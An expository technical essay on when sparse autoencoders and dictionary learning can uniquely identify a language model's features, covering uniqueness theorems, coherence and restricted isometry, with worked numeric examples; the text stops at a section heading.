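# Identifiability and recoverability in sparse dictionary learning: what random-dictionary baselines show about interpretability evaluations

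## Sparse dictionaries, and the difference between recovering a structure and identifying its basis

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for finding a fixed collection of directions such that each vector in a large set is a weighted sum of a few of them. The collection is called the dictionary, each direction is an atom, and the weights for a vector are its code. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field used the idea to model how brains process sensory input. Since about 2023 it has also been a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

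In that field, each vector is an activation, the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input (in a language model, one token, which is a word or part of a word). Researchers fit a dictionary to millions of activations, look at the texts on which a given atom has a nonzero weight, and often find a theme, such as apostrophes or court cases. This does not establish that the atoms are the network's own features, because more than one dictionary can preserve what is in the activations well enough for people to read and edit concepts through it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern with experiments in which dictionary models with some parts frozen at random values scored close to fully trained models on several standard evaluations.

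### Why more directions than dimensions

Many neurons (individual coordinates of the activation) are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things instead of standing for one concept. There is little reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream, the running sum that a transformer's layers read from and add to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that no operation there singles out the neuron axes, so the direction for a concept may point anywhere.

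A rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that lie along two neuron axes. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. Superposition is the stronger claim that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks. When features were often active, the network gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them than it had dimensions.

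Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ independently be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and store only $h = f_1 - f_2$. A readout that clips negative values to zero, $\max(0,h)$ for $f_1$ and $\max(0,-h)$ for $f_2$, is wrong only when both features are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. It explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are. Storing both features in one dimension therefore causes little error, provided that they seldom coincide and the readout is nonlinear.

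The general picture is a sum

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j f_j ,$$

where $x$ is an activation with $n$ entries, the $f_j$ are $M > n$ feature directions, and nearly all the coefficients $a_j$ are zero on any one input. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write out what this takes for granted. The sum is exact. The coefficients are never negative, each one tracks a concept that a person could recognise, and no two directions overlap by more than a small amount. These are hypotheses about trained networks, and a dictionary method will return a dictionary whether or not they hold.

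### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to estimate such a dictionary from activations is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation into a code $z$ and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b' .$$

The columns of $D$ are called atoms. A latent is one entry of $z$ together with its atom, and there are normally many more latents than dimensions. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B each had 73,728 latents, or 32 per dimension. The average number of latents active on a token, called the L0, was between 80 and 320, depending on the setting.

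Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained one of the early SAEs for language models. Their loss has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right],$$

a squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (the L1 norm). They kept every atom at unit length, because otherwise training could double the atoms, halve the coefficients and lower the penalty with no change in the reconstruction.

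The function $\sigma$ determines which latents stay on. With ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, any positive value passes, and the L1 penalty has to push unneeded latents down to zero. The penalty also shrinks the latents that should be on. If the right coefficient on a single unit-length atom is $a$, then minimising $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, which is too small. Later designs control the number of active latents more directly:

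- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK makes the same selection over a whole batch of inputs, so that $k$ is only an average and some inputs get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$, passes values above it unchanged and removes those below. Its penalty falls on the count of active latents, with a smoothed gradient because a count changes in jumps.

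Suppose one input yields the latent values 5, 4 and 3, and another yields 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK with $k=2$ keeps 5 and 4 from the first input and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK with the same average of two latents per input keeps the four largest values overall, so it keeps all three from the first input and one from the second. JumpReLU with every threshold at 2.5 keeps all three from the first input and none from the second.

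Researchers usually judge the reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that $\hat{x}$ captures, with 1 for a perfect copy. Neither this measure nor the training loss includes the feature directions $f_j$, so neither measures how closely the atoms match the features. Cunningham and colleagues, however, wanted a dictionary in which every unknown "ground truth" feature of the network has an atom close to it. Only the sparsity assumption connects the loss to that goal, and the assumption also affects which atoms the SAE learns. For example, a narrow SAE may have a single latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as characters), where a wider one has separate latents for digits in base64 and letters in base64. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the dictionary-learning objective splits such hierarchies by itself,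 whatever the network does with them, so the split alone does not show that the network lacks a general notion of base64.

### Recoverability and identifiability

A latent structure, such as a subspace, the value of a concept, or the activation itself, is recoverable through a dictionary if someone can read it back from the codes and atoms, whatever the atoms are. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine it uniquely, up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. These ambiguities are unavoidable because reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change it, and neither does doubling an atom while halving its coefficient.

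Two points in a plane can show the difference between recovering a structure and identifying its basis. Let the true atoms be the horizontal and vertical unit vectors, and let the data be $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. In the true axes each point needs one coefficient, so the L1 norms of the coefficients are 3 and 2. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, to $u_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and allow negative coefficients, the first point becomes $2.12\,u_1 + 2.12\,u_2$, with an L1 norm of about 4.24, and the second becomes $1.41\,u_1 - 1.41\,u_2$, with an L1 norm of about 2.83. Both pairs of axes reconstruct both points perfectly, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them, but sparsity, as measured by the L1 norm, can. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$ from 0 to 90 degrees, the total L1 norm is $5(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$, which is lowest at 0 and 90 degrees, where the axes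 match the true ones up to order and sign.

In a round Gaussian cloud, by contrast, the two coordinates are independent normal variables with the same standard deviation $s$, so rotating the cloud does not change its distribution. In any pair of perpendicular axes, nearly every point needs two coefficients, and their average L1 norm is $2s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about $1.6s$. A larger dictionary does not single out a pair of axes either, because rotating all its atoms together with the encoder leaves the expected loss unchanged. The data determine the plane, and any pair of perpendicular axes in it can reconstruct every point exactly, but more data of the same kind would not identify the axes.

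This is an old difficulty in statistics. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) study it for neural networks in general in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Many models determine their internal representation only up to a rotation. Independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals, can then find the original axes if the underlying variables are independent and not Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues also compared two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M. Matching their coordinates one to one left an average error of 0.219, relative to the diameter of the representation, and the best rotation reduced it to 0.150. Independent component analysis, without being given that rotation, reduced the error to 0.202, about a quarter of the reduction that the best rotation achieved.

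In a cleaner experiment, Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, trained classifiers on synthetic data with known latent variables and as many neurons as variables. The variables were either spread over a sphere or sparse and non-negative, and the network ended in either a linear layer or a ReLU. Over ten random seeds, all four combinations recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map. Only the sparse data with the ReLU gave neurons that each followed one variable, and that alignment took longer to emerge. A researcher who tested only whether a linear map could read out the variables would have found no difference between the four combinations.

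Even in the plane, sparsity singles out the true axes only if enough points lie on them. Suppose we add one point at $(3,2)$, where both features are on, and compare the true axes with axes turned by 33.7 degrees, one of which passes through the new point. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 10 on the true axes and 10.5 on the turned ones. If we add the same point twice more, the sums become 20 on the true axes and 17.8 on the turned ones. The turned axes then also need fewer nonzero coefficients, 7 rather than 8. Features that usually fire together in a steady ratio can be encoded more sparsely as one. Shi and colleagues describe the same effect in real SAEs, where a latent for a conjunction of two properties reduces the number of active latents by one and can displace the more general latent. The uniqueness theorems give conditions on the data under which the true dictionary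 is the only solution.

### From the activation to the code

Claims about SAEs conflate several targets: the activation, a subspace of it, the label of a concept, an atom, and the code. Success with one does not imply success with another.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still lose a subspace. Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so a reconstruction that drops a direction with one per cent of the variance can still score 0.99, even if the network depends on that direction. An SAE can also have many latents for a direction that has little effect on the network's output. In a case study by Braun and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activations' component along that direction with values from other inputs, at positions after the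 first token, barely changed the model's output. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained partly on its effect on the output had two latents there.

Knowing the subspace does not guarantee that a concept can be read from it. In the one-dimensional example above, the whole space is a single known line, but a linear probe explains only half the variance of $f_1$. No readout, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish $f_1$ and $f_2$ both being on from both being off, because $h$ is 0 in either case.

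Being able to read a concept from the latents does not identify an atom either. When the earlier points $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are written in axes turned by 45 degrees, the horizontal feature's value is exactly $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ on every point. A classifier that uses only $z_2$ can tell which of the two features is present, since $z_2$ is positive for the first point and negative for the second. It gets every label right even though both atoms are 45 degrees away from both features. This matters for what follows because predicting labelled concepts from one or a few latents is a standard test of SAEs.

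Even a correct dictionary may not determine the codes. Suppose the correct dictionary has three atoms in the plane, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The point $(2,1)$ is then 2 of the first atom plus 1 of the second, or 1 of the first plus 1.41 of the third. Both codes are exact and use two latents, but they imply that different concepts are present. An L1 penalty would favour the second code (2.41 against 3), but a limit of two active latents alone would favour neither. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a more general result in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. For some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses every atom has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents for a nonzero share of the inputs. The theorem doesn't cover all dictionaries, but it shows that we can't infer stable codes from a stable dictionary alone.

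The literature's terms obscure these distinctions, especially "recovery", which often means identification. In classical work on dictionary learning, which Dorrell surveys, recovering the true factors means finding the dictionary that generated the data. Cunningham and colleagues use the word in the same way when they write that an L1 penalty can recover ground-truth features. Korznikov and colleagues define a feature's recovery as its cosine similarity to the nearest atom, so their headline percentages are feature match rates, the share of true features with an atom close enough to count. In Shi and colleagues' scale of claims, accessibility means that some decoder reads a feature's value to a stated accuracy, while identification means finding the feature's direction from the data. They note that a feature can be accessible without being identified.

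### Three meanings of "true basis"

Whether an SAE has found the true basis depends on what makes a basis true. ("Basis" is used loosely here, since a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is not strictly a basis.) Three different standards are in use.

In a synthetic test, the generating dictionary is the set of directions used to produce the data. The experimenter draws these ground-truth features first and builds every activation from them, so there is a fact about whether a learned atom matches one. A language model's activations are not built this way, so a generating dictionary for a real network is a statistical model of the activations, which may fit well or badly.

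Another standard is the set of directions the network uses in its computations. The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. It argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses "atom" to mean a linear direction with a specific function in the model, which is a stricter sense than in an SAE, where an atom is any column of the decoder. There may also be no single set of directions that the network uses. One part of a network could read an activation along a separate direction for each animal while another part reads the same activation along directions for size and furriness, and neither set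 would be more real than the other.

Whether the network uses a direction is a causal question, so answering it requires interventions, but even these can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* examines activation patching, which overwrites part of an activation with values from another input. It shows that patching a subspace can change the output as intended and still give a false picture of how the model produces the behaviour.

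The last standard is reproducibility: the true atoms are those that every training run returns. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* makes this precise. Train two SAEs independently on the same distribution, with dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ and encoders $g$ and $g'$. The model is nearly identifiable if some reordering $\Pi$ of the latents, with sign flips allowed, gives

$$\lVert D - D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_D \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert g(x) - \Pi g'(x)\rVert_2 \le \epsilon_z$$

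for almost every activation $x$, with both error bounds small. The definition covers codes as well as atoms, and its great advantage is that anyone can test it on a real network, with no knowledge of the truth. It is also a minimum requirement for the other standards when there is one right answer to find, since two runs that return different dictionaries cannot both have found it.

But runs can agree on the wrong dictionary. With three copies of the point $(3,2)$ in the data, the pair of perpendicular axes with the lowest L1 penalty is the one rotated by 33.7 degrees. Any run that minimises this penalty over such pairs will return it, so the runs would agree perfectly, but their dictionary would contain neither of the directions that generated the points.

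## When the data determine a sparse dictionary uniquely

Uniqueness involves two questions. The first is whether each activation has only one sparse code when we already know the dictionary. The second is whether only one dictionary gives all the activations sparse codes, when the activations are all we have. Mathematicians and engineers studied both questions long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, and their theorems show what must be true of a network's activations before we can call an SAE's atoms the only possible answer.

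### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ active atoms, give the same activation. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. The codes can therefore differ only if some set of $2k$ or fewer atoms is linearly dependent, meaning that one atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The size of the smallest dependent set is the dictionary's spark. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation has more than one exact code with $k$ or fewer active atoms. If it is $2k$ or less, some activation has at least two, because we can split the smallest dependent set into two groups of at most $k$ atoms and write the same vector as a weighted sum of either group.

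The three atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the previous section have a spark of 3, so codes with one active atom are unique but codes with two need not be. This is why the point $(2,1)$ had two different two-atom codes. Zhou and Klindt use the spark condition to prove that sparse coding can recover individual latent variables from polysemantic neurons, and they offer this result as an explanation of why SAEs work.

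Spark has practical drawbacks. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that deciding whether a matrix satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in practical time for every large dictionary. Under spark, two atoms one degree apart also count as independent, even though a tiny error in the activation could make us confuse them.

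Mutual coherence, written $\mu$, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Any $s$ atoms are independent if $\mu(s-1)<1$, because each diagonal entry in the table of their inner products then outweighs the rest of its row. Comparing two codes involves up to $2k$ atoms, so codes are unique if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that adds one atom at a time, finds the code under the same condition. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition as $\mu(k-1)<1$, which is too weak. The three atoms in the plane have $\mu \approx 0.71$ and satisfy it for $k=2$, but $(2,1)$ has two codes.

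The restricted isometry property controls errors as well. A dictionary has it at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dv\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2$$

for every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. In words, any $2k$ atoms are close to perpendicular. If $\delta<1$, codes are unique, and if two codes produce nearly the same activation, then the codes themselves are close. For small enough $\delta$, minimising the L1 norm finds the right code. But checking the property exactly means examining every set of $2k$ atoms, and this too is NP-hard.

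All three conditions depend only on the dictionary, so a designer can construct one that meets them. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs a dictionary for which no two different $k$-sparse codes give the same noiseless activation. Randomly drawn atoms also do well on these conditions, as the next calculation shows, so having unique codes is not evidence that a dictionary's atoms play any role in the network.

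### The guarantees for 73,728 random atoms

A random dictionary of the size Korznikov and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, with about 160 active. Any 2,304 of the random atoms are linearly independent with probability one, and any 2,305 vectors in this space are dependent. The spark is therefore 2,305, so exact codes with up to 1,152 active atoms, about seven times the number in use, are unique. Garfinkle and Hillar prove more generally that almost every matrix with at least $2k$ rows satisfies the spark condition. This condition makes sparse codes unique but does not guarantee that they exist, and an activation that did not come from the random dictionary will almost surely have no exact code with 160 atoms, or even 1,152.

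The coherence guarantee is far weaker. The cosine between two random atoms has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021. Among 2.7 billion pairs, the largest cosine is about 6.3 standard deviations from zero, or 0.13. The condition becomes $k<4.3$, so the guarantee stops at 4 active atoms. Even the best arrangement of atoms would raise this limit to at most 24. The table of inner products has rank at most 2,304, so the squares of its entries must sum to at least $73{,}728^2/2{,}304$, which means some pair of atoms must have a cosine of at least 0.0205.

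Restricted isometry gives an intermediate answer. Two codes with 160 active atoms involve at most 320 atoms between them. For a typical set of 320 random atoms, $\lVert Dv\rVert^2$ lies between about 0.39 and 1.88 times $\lVert v\rVert^2$, so $\delta$ is about 0.88. But the definition covers all of the roughly $10^{893}$ such sets. The usual proof for random dictionaries sums the failure probability over all the sets, and at this size it works only up to about 45 active atoms. This limit comes from the proof, so codes with 160 active atoms may still be stable.

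The code may no longer be unique when the reconstruction is imperfect. If two codes each reconstruct the same activation with an error of length at most $\epsilon$, then $D(z-z')$ has length at most $2\epsilon$, and the codes are at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ apart. If the activation has length 1 and the reconstructions capture 80 per cent of its squared length, then $\epsilon \approx 0.45$, and with the typical figure of 0.39 for $1-\delta$ the limit is 1.43. The codes are about 0.9 long, and two with no active atom in common would be about 1.26 apart, so the bound allows two completely different codes. If the reconstructions capture 99 per cent, the limit falls to 0.32, and the codes have to agree on most of their weight.

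Errors in the activation are much more damaging near the spark limit, where they could grow by a factor of thousands in the code. Comparing two codes with 1,152 active atoms each involves 2,304 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. In a typical set of that size, some combination whose coefficient vector has length 1 produces a vector only about 1/2,304 long.

An encoder may still fail to find the code. Suppose that 160 coefficients equal 1, the rest are zero, and an encoder scores each latent by the inner product of its atom with the activation. The active latents score about 1 on average and the other 73,568 score about 0. Overlaps between atoms add noise with a standard deviation of 0.26 to every score. Because there are so many inactive latents, about 45 of the 160 highest-scoring latents would be wrong, even though the exact code is unique. A trained encoder can have better weights, but it is still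 usually one matrix followed by a cut-off. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work in which encoders of this kind were too simple to find the code even with a fixed dictionary.

### Unique dictionaries

Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, give a small example of how data can determine the atoms. Take three atoms in three dimensions, with two active at a time. Each data point lies in one of three planes, and each plane contains two of the atoms. Suppose one plane contains four data points, no two on the same line through the origin. A rival dictionary of three atoms also has three planes, which must cover these four points, so one rival plane contains at least two of them. Two such points and the origin determine a plane, so this rival plane is the original one. If three more points lie only in the second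 plane and two only in the third, the same argument fixes those planes too, and the atoms are the lines where the planes meet.

Nine points can also fail to determine the dictionary. The three planes of one three-atom dictionary can cross the three planes of a different one in nine lines. If one data point lies on each line, every point has a code with two active atoms in both dictionaries. Cohen and Gillis use this arrangement to refute a published uniqueness theorem. It would not arise by chance, because points that fall at random in the planes land on those lines with probability zero.

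In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a general version for $m$ atoms with $k$ active. If the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the data include enough varied points for every set of $k$ atoms, then any dictionary of $m$ atoms that gives every data point an exact $k$-sparse code is the true one, up to order and scale. They place no other condition on that dictionary or on the algorithm that produced it. An earlier theorem by Aharon and colleagues, as Cohen and Gillis describe it, also required that no other $k$-dimensional subspace contain $k+1$ of the points, which comes close to assuming uniqueness.

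Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires $k+1$ random points for each set of $k$ atoms, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ points in total. For 73,728 atoms with 160 active, $\binom{m}{k}$ is about $10^{494}$, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 512 million activations. No practical SAE meets the theorem's conditions, though fewer points may well be enough, since the number it gives is sufficient but not necessary.

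Garfinkle and Hillar weaken several of the assumptions. Data from only $m$ well-chosen sets of atoms can be enough, although the number of points needed is still about $10^{501}$ here. They also allow noise, and show that if the reconstruction error is below a threshold, the error in the atoms is at most proportional to it.

An example of theirs shows why the threshold matters. Suppose the true atoms are perpendicular and each data point is one atom. A second dictionary replaces the first two atoms with a single atom halfway between them and a zero vector. The first two points then each have an error of length 0.71, and the others are still exact. A tolerance of 0.71 would accept this dictionary, although it has lost both atoms. With 1,000 atoms and one point for each, its explained variance is about 0.999. The theorem limits the error on every point, whereas explained variance averages over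 the data and can miss an error that the theorem rules out.

Knowing the number of atoms also matters. In Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, if each of the $m$ true atoms appears in $r$ of the chosen sets and the learned dictionary has $\bar m$ atoms, then the dictionary contains at least $m-(r-1)(\bar m-m)$ of the true atoms. With 73,728 true atoms and $r=160$, 100 surplus atoms reduce the guarantee to 57,828 atoms, and 464 surplus atoms remove it. Nobody knows the number of features in a language model anywhere near that accurately. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves an approximate identifiability result for an unknown number of features, but it assumes that each input has few active features and that their directions are almost perpendicular.

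### Fewer samples, and the problem of search

Recovery needs far fewer samples when there are no more atoms than dimensions. If $D$ is square and invertible, then $z=D^{-1}x$, so each latent is a fixed weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and we can look for the weighted sums that are most often zero. Spielman, Wang and Wright turned this into an efficient algorithm. As Cohen and Gillis summarise the result, roughly $m\log m$ samples are enough for exact recovery with $k$ up to the order of $\sqrt{m}$. For 2,304 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, ignoring constants, that means up to about 48 active atoms and about 18,000 samples. A dictionary with 32 atoms per dimension has no inverse, so this argument does not apply to it.

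Another line of work studies the L1 objective near the true dictionary. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning*, call a dictionary locally identifiable if it is a local minimum of the objective. Gribonval and Schnass had shown that about $m\log m$ samples ensure this for a square dictionary with low coherence $\mu$, but only if the number of atoms is at most of order $1/\mu^2$. Wu and Yu apply that limit only to the number of *active* atoms, and they show that local identifiability generally fails beyond it. They tested this with ten atoms in ten dimensions. For each setting, they generated ten batches of 2,000 signals, started a learning algorithm at the true dictionary and measured how far it moved away. The results agreed well with the predicted boundary. For dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, Geng and colleagues had earlier obtained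 a limit of order $1/\mu$.

A local minimum need not be the global one. In the previous section, the data $(3,0)$, $(0,2)$ and three copies of $(3,2)$ gave a total L1 norm of 20 on the true axes and 17.8 on axes turned by 33.7 degrees. As the axes turn, the total first rises, to 20.1 at about 6 degrees, and it also rises if we turn them the other way. The true pair is therefore locally identifiable among perpendicular axes. An algorithm that starts close enough to the true pair will stay there, but one that starts elsewhere can reach the turned axes, where the total is lower.

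*Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (2025) gives a global guarantee for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Sun and Huang minimise a weighted sum of L1 norms, one for each atom's coefficients, plus $\tfrac12\log\det DD^\top$, which measures the volume of the dictionary. If the data are exact and the codes spread widely enough over the possible directions, every global minimum is the true dictionary, up to the order and scale of its atoms. The codes are also unique if L1 minimisation recovers every $k$-sparse code from that dictionary.

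Sun and Huang show that random Gaussian sparse codes spread widely enough with high probability, given a constant times $(m^2/n)\log(m^2/n)$ samples in $n$ dimensions. This expression is about 35 million at Gemma's size, but in their probability bound the factor multiplying it grows with $(m/k)^2$. With 160 active atoms, the bound requires about 3.7 trillion samples. Standard SAE losses also have no volume term, so the theorem does not cover them even with that much data.

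Even a unique optimum may be hard to find. Tillmann, and separately Razaviyayn and colleagues, proved that versions of dictionary learning are NP-hard, and Sun and Huang acknowledge that no known algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global optimum of their objective. The hardness proofs concern the worst case, so they do not show that learning a language model's dictionary is infeasible. Still, a uniqueness theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the optimal dictionary.

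### Agreement between independent runs

The classical theorems compare a learned dictionary with the one that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues instead prove one negative and one positive theorem about run-to-run identifiability, the previous section's standard of agreement between independent runs.

The proof of the negative theorem from the previous section, on stable dictionaries with unstable codes, uses a dictionary with two perpendicular atoms, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and two more in the same plane, proportional to $e_1+\kappa e_2$ and $\kappa e_1+e_2$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. For $\kappa=0.5$, the point $(1,1)$ is $e_1+e_2$, and it is also 0.745 times the sum of the other two atoms. One encoder could always use the first pair and another the second. Both would be continuous and equally accurate, but they would activate different latents. The construction is extreme because all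 the atoms lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions. At Gemma's size, that would put 73,728 atoms in 160 of the 2,304 dimensions. But the ambiguity needs only a few atoms that share a plane.

For the positive result, Nelson and colleagues relax restricted isometry. Their approximate version considers only the sets of atoms that actually occur: take two independent inputs, combine their active atoms, and require the inequality for that combined set. If both SAEs satisfy this at level $\delta$, reconstruct every input with an error of at most $\epsilon$, and meet some conditions on the variety of the codes, then there are a reordering $\pi$ and signs $s_i=\pm1$ for which

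$$\lVert d_i-s_i d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert \le 2C\eta, \qquad \eta=\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}},$$

$$\lVert z-\Pi z'\rVert \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}+\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,C\eta\,(B+\epsilon)}{1-\delta}.$$

Here $\Pi$ applies the reordering and signs to the second code, $B$ is the greatest length of an activation, $\zeta$ measures the variety of the codes, and $C$ depends only on $\delta$. The first term in the code bound is the one we had for a known dictionary. The second arises because the dictionary is learned. Both bounds go to zero with $\epsilon$ if everything else stays fixed.

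The proof resembles the argument with the three planes. The atoms that are active together on an input span a subspace. Since both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, each subspace in one SAE must lie close to a subspace in the other. Two subspaces that share a single atom meet in a line, which identifies that atom.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for language models. The most demanding is the limit on reconstruction error:

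$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\left(\tfrac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

For activations of length 1 and $k=40$, the theorem requires the error on every input to be at most about 0.0066, even with the most favourable values, $\delta=0$ and $\zeta\approx1$. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on inputs scaled to length 1, so its typical error was about 0.41, roughly sixty times the limit. The theorem's bounds therefore do not apply to an SAE like this, though it does identify what should help two runs agree.

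The condition on co-occurrence is also questionable. It requires, for each latent, two inputs that have only that active latent in common. This fails if one latent implies another. For example, if a latent for digits in base64 text fires only when a general base64 latent does, any two inputs that share the first also share the second. A single latent that fires on every token would break the condition for all the others. Such implications are common in language, although an SAE can avoid them by learning only the narrower latents.

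Another condition requires the codes for each observed set of $k$ active latents to vary in all $k$ dimensions. Nelson and colleagues originally assumed something weaker, which did not ensure that the varied inputs also share a set of active latents in the second SAE, as the proof requires. They found this gap when they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help formalise the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The revised condition closes the gap. (The Lean proof starts from a version of this condition that they derive by hand.) They regard failures of the revised condition as pathological, but it fails if the activations vary locally in fewer than $k$ dimensions, which seems quite possible for a language model when $k=160$.

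Approximate restricted isometry is easier to measure than the full property, but the measurement is an average. Nelson and colleagues compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products for a set of atoms and average their squared distances from 1. A linearly dependent set of 80 atoms has an eigenvalue of zero, which adds only about 0.0125 to this average, so a low score cannot rule out ambiguous codes. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions the expected score is about 0.10, whereas the trained TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.18. Random atoms are better conditioned than the trained ones by this measure, which again shows that how well a dictionary works as a code is a separate question from how it relates to the network. Nelson and colleagues say that satisfying their condition does not establish that an SAE has found the generating dictionary.

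Trained ReLU and TopK SAEs usually allow only positive coefficients, so their dictionaries often contain both an atom and its near opposite. An exactly opposite pair has a coherence of 1 and a spark of 2, and adding the same amount to both coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Nelson and colleagues therefore allow negative coefficients in their modified SAEs.

### What the autoencoder's loss determines

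Some recent theorems analyze the SAE loss directly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution if almost every input has at most one active feature, there are enough latents, and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. When only feature $j$ is active, an encoder made of the true directions gives the right value on latent $j$ and zero or less on the others, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. But at most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can have pairwise inner products of zero or less. In 2,304 dimensions that is 4,608 features, far below the 73,728 latents of the SAEs on Gemma. The sparsity assumption is also far from holding in an SAE with 160 active latents.

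Tang and colleagues cover a wider family of dictionary methods, again for extremely sparse features. They show that the loss is close to its minimum if and only if the model correctly reconstructs each feature when that feature is active alone. A model can do this without having an atom for each feature. For example, a ReLU SAE can have two latents for every coordinate of the activation, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. This SAE reconstructs every activation exactly, because $\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)=t$, and its atoms are the coordinate axes and their opposites. About half its latents are active on a typical input, so a limit on active latents would exclude it. But a TopK SAE with $k=160$ may still reconstruct a lone feature from as many as 160 latents, none of which points along the feature.

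Perfect reconstruction under a strict limit on active latents does not guarantee uniqueness either. Wang and colleagues report a result by Song and colleagues that a TopK SAE with zero reconstruction error satisfies a round-trip condition, so the spark of its dictionary is greater than $2k$. But the round trip must return every $k$-sparse code unchanged, including codes that no activation in the data produces, so zero error on the data alone is not enough. In the example with four atoms in a plane, an encoder that always uses $e_1$ and $e_2$ reconstructs every point exactly with two active latents, yet the spark is 3, below $2k = 4$.

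Training can also stop before it reaches a global minimum. Tang and colleagues prove that in some local minima, one latent responds to several features while others never activate. This can happen, for example, when two perpendicular features are equally common and never occur together, and an SAE has two latents but keeps only the larger. If the first latent has the larger value for both features, the second never contributes to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and cannot improve. The first can then do no better than point halfway between the features, which loses half of their squared length, even though an exact solution exists with one latent for each feature.

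## What trained autoencoders find when the true features are known

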